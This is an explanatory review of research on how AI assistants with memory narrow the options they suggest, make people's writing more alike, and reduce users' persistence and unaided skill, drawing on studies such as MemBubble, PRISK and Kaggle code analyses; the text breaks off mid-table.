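Tan and colleagues made this comparison in MemBubble, a set of 1,000 cases built from real chatbot conversations. A language model extracted a lasting preference from each conversation, such as using Python for cloud software. A second model, which did not see the preference, then wrote a question about the same category in a different situation, such as which programming language to teach in high school. The researchers mixed the original conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones to make a user's history.

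Six models answered each question ten times with no memory, ten times with the full history, and ten times with each of five memory systems. Another model then sorted each set of ten answers into groups, putting two answers in the same group if a user who had read one would gain little from reading the other.

The main measure of variety is entropy. If *pⱼ* is the share of the ten answers that fall into group *j*, then

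*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log₂ *pⱼ*

With groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four terms are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to 1.85 bits. With groups of 8, 1 and 1, the terms are 0.258, 0.332 and 0.332, which add up to 0.92 bits. If all ten answers do the same job, the total is 0. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the number of equally common answers that would have the same variety, which is about 3.6 for 1.85 bits and about 1.9 for 0.92 bits.

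Averaged over the models and memory systems, entropy was 34.1% lower with a memory system than without memory, and 34.7% lower than with the full history. With GPT-5.6-Luna, all ten answers did the same job in about 34% of cases with a memory system, compared with about 6% without memory and 9.5% with the full history.

In one case, a French-speaking user had called the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny a genius, and GPT-5.6-Luna had to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, it named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times out of ten and three other musicians once each. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times, and with the fifth it named him nine times. Seven of those nine answers had him representing France, and one of the seven noted that he is American.

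Tan and colleagues kept only questions that had drawn varied answers from a model without memory, so the 34% figure does not describe everyday requests. Each question asked for a single answer, so a user who asks once sees one musician with or without memory. The loss would affect someone who asks again, or who asks many similar questions and keeps getting the same favorite. No one checked whether the missing answers would have been useful to the user. The change in situation makes it likely that they would have been, but Tan and colleagues accept that whether a stored preference applies is sometimes debatable.

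### Why the full history narrows answers less

| What the model received | Average change in entropy from no memory |
|---|---|
| Full history | +2.4% |
| Notes and past messages from MemoryOS | −21.8% |
| A few whole past conversations | −22.8% |
| Notes and past messages from MemoryBank | −39.6% |
| Notes from A-Mem | −39.9% |
| Notes from Mem0 | −46.7% |

The full history contains the same preference as the notes, yet it hardly reduced variety on average. Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but their results suggest one. In the full history, the remark about Metheny is one of hundreds of messages on many different subjects. A memory system picks out the few items closest to the question and puts them beside it, so the model has little other information about the user.

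If this is right, which memories are selected should matter more than how the notes are worded, and one comparison supports that. When the software retrieved one whole past conversation, GPT-5.6-Luna gave 1.27 fewer distinct answers out of ten than it did without memory. With a single item from MemoryBank, A-Mem or Mem0, it gave 1.13 to 1.29 fewer. With twenty whole conversations, it gave 0.88 fewer, presumably because most of them were about other topics. Adding unrelated conversations to the history also reduced the narrowing in all four systems that store notes, but never eliminated it.

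Models may also give retrieved text too much weight. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives each piece of text while it writes. Models gave memories more than twice as much attention per token as they gave the user's question. The memory systems also returned items when nothing in the store was relevant. Plain retrieval of past dialogue did less damage overall than systems that summarize the user. But plain retrieval did worst with two of the models on the part of the test closest to narrowing, which measured how similar a model's answers to different questions were.

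Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception to these averages. With the full history, it lost about a quarter of its variety, as much as with whole retrieved conversations and more than with MemoryOS. Giving a model the full history therefore does not always prevent narrowing.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Tan and colleagues tested several ways users might increase variety themselves. Adding an instruction to give each user a novel answer had little effect. Asking the question in ten different wordings, and taking one answer to each, increased variety with every memory system. It also increased variety without memory, so the gap between answers with and without memory remained. It helped little to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, above its normal level. Having the model reason for longer tended to reduce variety slightly.

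They did not test the most obvious remedy, which is to ask for five different options in one reply. In their tests, the model wrote each answer without seeing the others, so it had no record of having already recommended Metheny. If it had just written his name, it might well move on to someone else. Users can also restore the range by turning memory off for that question, if their assistant allows it and they think to do so.

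### Counting the useful options that disappear

A fall in variety counts as preference narrowing only if some of what disappeared was useful. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) addressed this with PRISK, a test of 13 models that combined 50 personas (descriptions of users) with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the different answers that models gave to any of the personas, about 20 in total. A language model then judged which of these would be useful to each persona.

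Let *V* be all the pooled answers to a question, *A* the ones useful to this persona, and *C* the ones the model gave. The two main measures are

coverage = |*C*| / |*V*|

useful-item recall = |*C* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|

Suppose the pool has twenty dinner recipes, eight of them vegetarian. An assistant that shows a vegetarian exactly those eight has only 40% coverage but 100% recall, so it has filtered well. If it shows her only two lentil curries, coverage falls to 10% and recall to 25%, and she misses six recipes she could have used.

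Wang and colleagues separately varied two kinds of personal context, a profile and a memory. The profile listed facts such as age, job, health and a stated preference. The memory consisted of passages retrieved from invented past conversations.

| What the model received | Useful-item recall | Rated usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.3% | 4.6 |
| Profile | 43.5% | 4.5 |
| Retrieved memory | 55.0% | 4.4 |
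| Both | 39.6% | 4.3 |

Wang and colleagues report the overall fall in recall as 41.7%, but this is in percentage points. Recall fell by just over half of its starting value. The profile lowered recall more than the memory did, and adding the memory to the profile lowered it only slightly further.

The people who rated the answers found them almost as useful as before. They may not have noticed that options were missing, or the missing options may have mattered little, since four good suggestions may serve someone as well as eight. The ratings fit both explanations, but the difference matters a lot for Ruth. She would lose very little if the assistant left out the fifth-best way to negotiate a salary, but not seeing the inspection team as an option could change where she lives.

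The losses also followed stereotypes. When asked about common kinds of side income, models steered personas aged 22 or under toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and women toward selling crafts and freelance photography. They tended not to suggest consulting to personas in poor health. This analysis covered one question and 42 possible answers, so some differences may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, facts about a user can narrow the options even when the user has expressed no preference.

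The exact size of these effects is doubtful. A language model judged what was useful to people who were partly or wholly invented, and human annotators agreed with such judgments about 84% of the time. The results also conflict. With a profile and three retrieved passages, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a recall of 30.6% in the main results but 62.5% in a later check of what appears to be the same setup. Both figures are well below its 83.0% recall without personal context, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

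Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalization. Models trained on averaged preferences serve an "average user" who may not exist, so a generic answer is not neutral either. In PRISK, however, the generic answers covered about twice as many of the options judged useful to each persona as the personalized ones did. This measure, recall, does not reflect whether an answer puts the best option first or explains it well, and those may be the main benefits of knowing the user. Gârbacea also recognizes the risk of narrowing and wants personalized systems to keep exposing people to diverse views.

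Wang and colleagues also had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal context. This nearly stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from mentioning irrelevant personal details, but raised its recall only from 30.6% to 38.9%. A model can evidently stop mentioning a user's age or job without restoring the options it left out.

### When users can compare both answers

Unlike those two tests, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge answers based on their own lives. The 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on their own memories and the other did not. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. When the researchers told the model to use personal context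 whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

The study describes how narrowing could produce such a result. A user who once asked for explanations suited to their profession later asks for a general overview of a topic and gets one written for that profession. Participants saw both answers side by side, so they could notice what was missing, which users of an ordinary assistant cannot do. But they judged the answers as a whole, and the number of headings and the length best predicted their choices, so the votes are weak evidence about the range of options.

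People's preferences also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5, they preferred the answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, while with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred those without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. Memory doesn't have to make answers worse, but companies may have trouble telling when it does. Among comparisons with a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, but an AI judge chose it 67.2% of the time. A company that relied on such a judge would probably make its assistant use memory more than its users want.

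### Filter bubbles in recommender systems

People worried about this kind of narrowing long before assistants had memories. In 2011 Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" for the idea that systems that recommend news, videos or products learn what people like and then show them little else. Researchers have since measured what people watch and listen to and found mixed effects, often weaker than feared.

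*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Some received podcast recommendations based on their music, and the others saw what was popular among people of their age, gender and country. Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.90%. Among people who played any podcasts, it reduced the variety of categories each person played, measured by entropy, by an average of 11.51%, but increased variety across listeners by 5.96%.

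Each listener's range narrowed while different listeners grew further apart, as one would expect from preference narrowing. But the figure for individual listeners doesn't cleanly measure cause and effect, because personalization also persuaded many more people to try podcasts, and someone who tries only one or two will usually have a low entropy. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found the opposite, with recommendations leaving each person's range unchanged or wider and making people more alike.

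One reason for the disagreement is that people also narrow their own choices. In the model in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), someone who enjoys one film learns that they will probably enjoy similar films and keeps choosing them, so recommendations can widen their range by telling them about other films. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) includes simulations in which recommendations create filter bubbles and others in which recommendations reduce them. Ruth might also have narrowed her own options without an assistant, considering only Denver and staying in her present job.

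Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) found that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations, if anything, make their viewing more moderate (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*). Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people and found little effect from deliberately slanted recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Participants in these experiments watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which makes the second result less reassuring.

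The YouTube results may not carry over to assistants, because language models seem to personalize more aggressively. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models people's real viewing histories and had them reorder the videos YouTube had recommended. When told only to personalize, the models produced rankings that would have exposed viewers to a narrower range of political views than YouTube's own. No viewers saw these rankings, so the study doesn't show whether they would have changed what people watched.

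An assistant's memory may also last longer than a recommender's. Hosseinmardi et al. found that when partisan viewers switched to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting their old taste within about 30 videos. Ruth's remark about managing people has stayed in her assistant's memory for two years, and she may have done nothing since that would prompt a revision. A recommender also shows many items at once, whereas an assistant may offer one suggestion with a persuasive reason. But Ruth can ask her assistant what it has left out, which is much harder to do with a recommender.

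### From narrower answers to narrower choices

MemBubble and PRISK measured what models wrote. The biggest gap in this evidence is that nobody has shown what users then considered or chose over months, though the Spotify experiment did record what people played. Users can still find an option that their assistant omits, because they also talk to friends, search the web and think of things themselves. Ruth's employer, for example, has already hinted at the inspection job, and a colleague might mention it too.

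The effect could also grow with time. If Ruth picks from a shortened list, the assistant may store her choice as further evidence of what she likes and shorten the next list. Some simulations of recommender systems show variety shrinking as users respond to recommendations and the system learns from their responses. MemBubble used fixed histories, so it could not detect this loop or the opposite case, in which a user notices the repetition, complains, and gets a wider range from then on.

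Researchers could randomly turn memory on or off for users of a real assistant for several months and record which options the users considered for decisions such as trips, purchases and job applications. Afterwards, they could show users the options that memory had removed and ask which ones they would have wanted to see. The users would then judge which options were useful, whereas PRISK used a language model to do so.

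## Whether assisted writing grows alike, and whether learning a writer's style prevents it

Different people's work can become more similar at several levels. Suppose a thousand engineers apply to the firm in Denver with help from the same assistant. Their letters may share wording, such as "proven track record", or a style, such as long words and no contractions. They may share a structure, such as praise for the firm followed by an anecdote. They may also share ideas, such as the same three reasons for wanting the job, or opinions, such as the view that bridges need more frequent inspection. Letters can be alike at one level and different at another, so evidence about their wording doesn't establish whether their ideas are alike.

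Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, similarly distinguish between effects on language, perspective and reasoning. They argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently, but accept that some standardization helps people communicate and coordinate.

### Better letters, less variety

Suppose recruiters most like letters that score 7 on a ten-point scale of formality. Two applicants, Ruth and Omar, each write two letters without help. Ruth's score 2 and 6, and Omar's score 4 and 8. A general-purpose assistant then rewrites all four to score 7. Every letter is now closer to what recruiters like, so neither applicant has reason to complain, but the letters are now all equally formal.

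An assistant that had learned each writer's habits might instead write both of Ruth's letters at 3 and both of Omar's at 7. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each writer + variance between the writers' averages

| How they write | Ruth's letters | Omar's letters | Within writers | Between writers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
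| Alone | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| With a general-purpose assistant | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With assistants that know them | 3, 3 | 7, 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With assistants that know them, Ruth and Omar write less like each other than they did alone, but each now writes the same letter every time. Spotify's podcast recommendations had a similar effect on listeners. A researcher who measured only the total variance in Ruth's and Omar's letters would see a modest fall and miss both changes. Most research on assisted writing compares texts by different people, so it can detect homogenization but not one writer's repetition.

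### Stories and ideas

Much of this research goes back to a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some people wrote short stories using plot ideas from an AI. As *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts, readers rated the stories written with AI as more creative, but also more similar to one another.

The similarity may have come from how the writers got their ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and the stories were about as varied as those written without AI.

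Other researchers soon found convergence in other tasks. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Padmakumar and He found it in argumentative essays, and Anderson and colleagues found it in brainstorming, where people felt more productive while their ideas grew more alike. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did. This often-cited result is weaker evidence about assisted writing because they compared people with a model working alone, and people who use AI usually change what it gives them.

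*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes the best summary so far, a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer. The meta-analysis combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. Overall, AI made people's work more similar. The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a specific problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It was small but detectable in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

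In a few of the studies, people also did new creative tasks after they had stopped using the AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. If later studies confirm this, Ruth's ideas could become more like other people's even when she works alone and has lost no ability. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the finding preliminary because so few studies tested it.

A meta-analysis is limited by the range of studies it includes. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users, and Dolan notes that few studies cover systems that adapt to their users.

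People who use different companies' assistants, such as Claude and ChatGPT, may still get similar suggestions. In another study that Dolan describes, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

### Style and meaning

The largest study of style is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 880,000 texts and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers measured how much writing complexity varied from text to text each month in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In all three, the variance declined after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

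The timing alone does not prove that AI was responsible. The abstracts had been growing more alike for years before ChatGPT's release, though their variance fell almost three times as fast afterward. Sourati and colleagues therefore tested whether the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written predicted later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The result for the stories deserves little weight, however, because the model assumed delays of up to 20 months and the data ended only 24 months after the release.

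A second test gives much better evidence about the cause. The researchers took texts that people had written before ChatGPT and had three models polish them. This reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50%, depending on the model and the type of text. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that software was also about six percentage points less accurate at inferring authors' personal characteristics from the polished texts. Some clues weakened, such as the link between pronouns and extraversion, while others remained, such as the link between negative words and neuroticism.

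The three models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, but newer ones have a similar effect. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models changed each feature in the same direction. On average, the new versions had fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words, and many more commas and dashes. Contractions became much rarer in transcribed speech but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, so the texts moved toward a common style.

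Whether rewriting preserves meaning is less clear. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical. But a rewrite can score high and still change an important point. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*. It kept most of the student's words but reversed the reason and deleted "perhaps".

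In 2021, students wrote 86 essays and then revised them after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions. The models changed it more, mostly in one direction, and produced essays unlike any that the students had written. Since the drafts and comments were the same, the difference must come from whether a student or a model revised them.

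Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the AI were nearly 70% more likely to take no side. This is weaker evidence than the revisions, though it is often the most quoted result. Participants chose how much to use the AI, and people with no strong opinion may have been happier to let it write for them. The group of heavy users was also small, with at most 27 people. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice.

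If models do make essays more neutral, they do so without being told to favor a side, unlike the biased autocomplete that shifted writers' opinions in earlier experiments. This shift would still affect decisions that depend on several people judging independently. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. AI had written or heavily edited about 21% of the reviews, and these gave scores a point higher on average and focused less on a paper's clarity and significance. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient or more rushed anyway, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

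### Whether ideas converge too

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) argues that researchers have often mistaken similar wording for similar ideas. The two are easier to separate in code, because programs can look alike and still solve a problem in different ways. Burtch analyzed 61,565 entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from the same data.

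One choice in these programs has become almost universal. A program that uses random numbers often starts from a fixed number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce its results. Any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT, the share of entries with a seed that used 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it rose by about 1.2 points a month, and it reached 91.9% in May 2026. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in the published regression this is the increase over the earlier rate.)

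Burtch then compared whole programs by their literal text and by what they seemed designed to do. Entries to the same contest became more alike in their text, but Burtch found no significant change in their approach. Most of the convergence was in routine matters such as variable names and data-loading code, while the choice of machine learning algorithm stayed as varied as before. The pattern also held among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so newcomers who rely on AI do not explain it.

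Burtch's explanation is that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the AI. A contestant tells the AI which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables, so contestants' variable names become more alike but their algorithms don't.

This is plausible, but the evidence that approaches have not converged is weaker than the evidence that code has converged. The average distance between approaches changed by −0.0007 a month relative to the earlier trend (95% confidence interval −0.0021 to 0.0006). That interval includes −0.0017, the change Burtch found for literal text, so approaches could have converged just as fast. A second measure, which counts the independent ways in which entries vary, makes an equally large fall unlikely. But contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches. Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason to try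 different approaches, because they are competing against one another.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested how much incentives matter when people write with AI. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini. The researchers promised some people a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality.

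Among people who wrote pitches with AI, those rewarded for originality produced more varied texts on six of seven measures. The stories showed a similar tendency, but it could have been due to chance. In both experiments, people writing with AI produced less varied texts than people writing alone, even when rewarded for originality. Those rewarded kept using the AI but copied less of its text, and their writing was slightly lower in quality.

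People's own editing also affected how similar the texts in the experiments were. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, and many of the story drafts opened with "I woke up". People who copied little from the AI wrote stories about as varied as those of people without it. But they chose how much to copy, so they may have been more original writers to begin with.

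The story results seem to contradict those from Kaggle, where contestants used similar code but kept their own approaches. By the time people submitted their stories, those written with AI were hardly more alike in wording than those written without it. They were still more alike on measures that combine meaning and style, even though everyone had up to five minutes to plan a story before the AI became available. The writers had changed the AI's words but kept some of the meaning or style it supplied.

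Burtch's explanation, that people's work becomes more alike in whatever they leave to the model, can account for both results. Of the people who had access to AI for their stories, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft, which means many of them left the structure to the AI and then rewrote the sentences. Burtch's explanation would also fit the meta-analysis, which found the most convergence when people used AI to generate ideas.

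### Asking for the writer's own voice

A personal assistant could help keep writing varied if it wrote as its user does. The simplest way to get this is to ask for it. In one of van Nuenen's tests, models were told to improve each story "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". This made the changes in style 32% smaller on average, but 85% of the features still moved in the same direction as without the instruction. The instruction did more to limit what the models added than what they removed. For example, they added far fewer emotional words but cut nearly as many uses of "I" and "my".

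Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, asked whether software could still identify the author of a message after an AI had rewritten it. They define the loss as

*E* = *A*(original) − *A*(rewritten)

where *A* is the share of messages that the software attributes to the right person. The software learned each person's style from other texts they had written without AI, and the AI rewrote the test messages for clarity and professionalism.

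| Type of text | Possible authors | Correct by chance | Correct for originals | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work email | 20 | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The news articles were an exception because each journalist repeatedly covered the same topics, so the software could rely on subject matter. The main test used a small open model, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash caused similar losses for blogs and email. Correcting only grammar and spelling caused much smaller losses. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss.

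With 20 bloggers to choose from, the software could identify every author from eight original posts. With AI-assisted posts, giving it more by the same person helped only until accuracy leveled off at about 50%. That is ten times the 5% expected from guessing, so some of each writer's style survived. The software might do better if it could study examples of each person's assisted writing.

Writers can lose their signatures without their writing becoming more alike. If an assistant gave every user a new and distinctive style, software would no longer recognize them, but their texts would be as varied as ever. Malik and Awan did find, however, that the rewritten texts also became more alike. They point out that losing one's signature can be useful, for example to someone who wants to remain anonymous. They tested whether software could recognize the writers, not whether people could. Ruth's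 father would probably recognize an email from her by what it was about, even if an assistant had polished it.

Neither study tested a real personal assistant. The models received one text and a brief instruction, whereas Ruth's assistant has two years of her mail to imitate. The results show that asking a model to keep someone's voice is not enough. An assistant with many examples of that voice could do considerably better.

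### Text that feels like one's own

Writers can also restore their own style by editing the draft themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people produce texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. For some texts, an AI wrote a draft from details the participants supplied, and they edited it to sound like themselves. They wrote the others alone.

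Editing the AI's drafts brought them closer to each participant's own style, not just to human writing in general. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another replaced a sentence about a spirit of boundless generosity with "an amazing man". But the edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to the participants' unaided writing, and they were more alike than texts people wrote alone. The participants did not seem to notice this. They rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

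The participants may have overlooked traces of the AI, or the traces may have been in features that people don't consider part of their style. The study may also understate how well they did, because it compared texts written for different occasions, such as vows and an apology by the same person, and people write differently for each. In any case, someone who already thinks a text sounds like them has no reason to keep editing, so users' satisfaction is not evidence that their writing has stayed distinct.

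Two experiments tested assistants that used material from the writer, with nearly opposite results. In the first, *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time. For half of them, the AI also had a description of their style, drawn from a sample of their writing. People felt less ownership of the texts they wrote with AI, by 0.85 to 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. Some of this gap may be due to the type of text, since they always wrote the email alone and the other two with AI.

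The effect of personalization is easier to interpret, because the researchers assigned it at random. Suggestions in the writer's own style raised the writer's sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though the AI's share of the final text also rose by about five percentage points. Without the style description, the suggestions for cover letters often used stock phrases such as "innovative mindset". Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether personalization made different people's letters less alike, though avoiding stock phrases would presumably help.

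The second experiment personalized the content of suggestions instead of their style. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two articles with opposing views and then write an argumentative essay. The AI based its suggestions on the full articles for 22 of them, and only on the passages they had highlighted for the other 24. Participants knew which method applied to them.

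| Measure | Suggestions from the full articles | Suggestions from own highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights made | 7.2 | 23.0 |
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Edits while writing | 1,847 | 588 |
| Share of the essay that was unchanged AI text | 71% | 92% |
| Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that people began highlighting to give the AI material rather than to understand what they read. This fits the data, since highlighting nearly half of an article is not very selective. The study is small, and the number of edits varied enormously between people. But the drop in ownership is more than twice the gain that Zhang and colleagues found from personalizing style, so the two results are unlikely to be the same effect measured differently.

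One likely reason is that the two assistants did different parts of the work. Zhang and colleagues' participants decided what to argue and got help with a sentence when they asked for it. Qin and colleagues' participants could ask for whole claims, reasons and rebuttals, ready to insert. Suggestions in a writer's own style may feel like help with saying what she means, while ready-made arguments built from her highlights may leave her with little to add. A personal assistant can do both, and Ruth's can select from her mail without her highlighting anything. In both experiments, personalization led people to keep more of the AI's text. For Ruth this could mean less variety, unless the personalized text is more distinctive to begin with.

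### The levels at which likeness is established

The evidence that AI rewriting makes people's styles more alike is strong. Models from different companies push texts in the same direction, and comparing the same text before and after rewriting leaves little doubt that the models cause the change. The evidence that wording becomes more alike is nearly as good, but people can undo much of this by editing, as the story writers did. How far everyday writing has already converged is less certain, because those estimates depend on timing and on software that guesses which texts are AI-written.

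There is some good evidence that texts become more alike in structure when people start from a complete AI draft, though the available measures do not cleanly separate structure from style and meaning. Whether ideas converge is disputed. They clearly can when the AI supplies them, but Burtch's contestants, who had their own ideas and a reason to protect them, showed little sign of it. The evidence is weakest that opinions converge. Models sometimes change what a text argues, but no study here has shown that the writers' own views became more alike as a result.

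If people's writing does converge in the parts they delegate, a personal assistant could make those parts less alike by drawing on what it knows about each user. When Ruth asks a general-purpose chatbot for a cover letter without saying why she wants the job, it has to supply reasons that would suit almost anyone. Her own assistant can take reasons from her notes and past letters, and might mention the night she closed a bridge in a snowstorm, which no other applicant could claim. Her letter would then be less like Omar's, but the same story could appear in every application she sends.

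## Loss of skill and persistence after using an assistant

An assistant that knows Ruth well may write a letter for her that is unlike anyone else's, but that doesn't show whether she could still write a good one without it. People often call any decline after using AI "atrophy", but the word covers four different things.

Ruth may lose the skill of comparing job offers, and her younger colleague may never learn it. But people who still have a skill can also do badly without help. If Ruth's assistant is down for a week, she may give up on a comparison after ten minutes because the work feels slow compared with an assistant that takes seconds. Or she may be slow on Monday, while she looks for her old spreadsheet, and be back to her normal speed by Wednesday.

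Each problem needs a different remedy. Ruth could probably relearn the skill in an evening, her colleague would need much longer to learn it, and someone who gives up too soon needs patience more than lessons.

### What an unaided test has to include

Suppose researchers test people without AI, randomly assign them to work with or without an assistant for a month, and then test everyone twice more without AI. These invented scores show what they might find.

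| What happened during the month | Before | Right after | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without an assistant and improved | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Used an assistant and lost skill | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Used an assistant and learned nothing new | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Used an assistant, learned, but needed time to readjust | 60 | 55 | 70 |

Right after the month ends, everyone who used an assistant scores below the people who worked without one. Researchers who give only that test therefore cannot tell whether users lost a skill, failed to learn it, or did worse only briefly. To see whether people gave up, researchers also have to record skipped questions and time spent, because a blank answer lowers the score as much as a wrong one.

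It is also hard to keep participants from using AI when they are assigned to work without it. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of these participants used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Without such checks, an experiment may compare AI users with other AI users and so find no harm.

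### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on giving up. It reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

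Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and the researchers told them mistakes carried no penalty, so skipping meant choosing not to try. The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college admission test.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
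|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying answers. The researchers excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

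Giving up explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment. Skipped problems count as unsolved, and this estimate assumes that people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers.

Ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have made adults forget how to subtract fractions. The people without AI had just done a dozen problems themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they had practice that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, but they did not test either explanation. Annoyance may also explain some of the difference, since the AI group had suddenly lost a very useful tool. In the second experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar,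 but it held only solutions they had already seen.

In that experiment, people with AI also reported how they had used it. Those who mainly asked for answers did worst.

| How people used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
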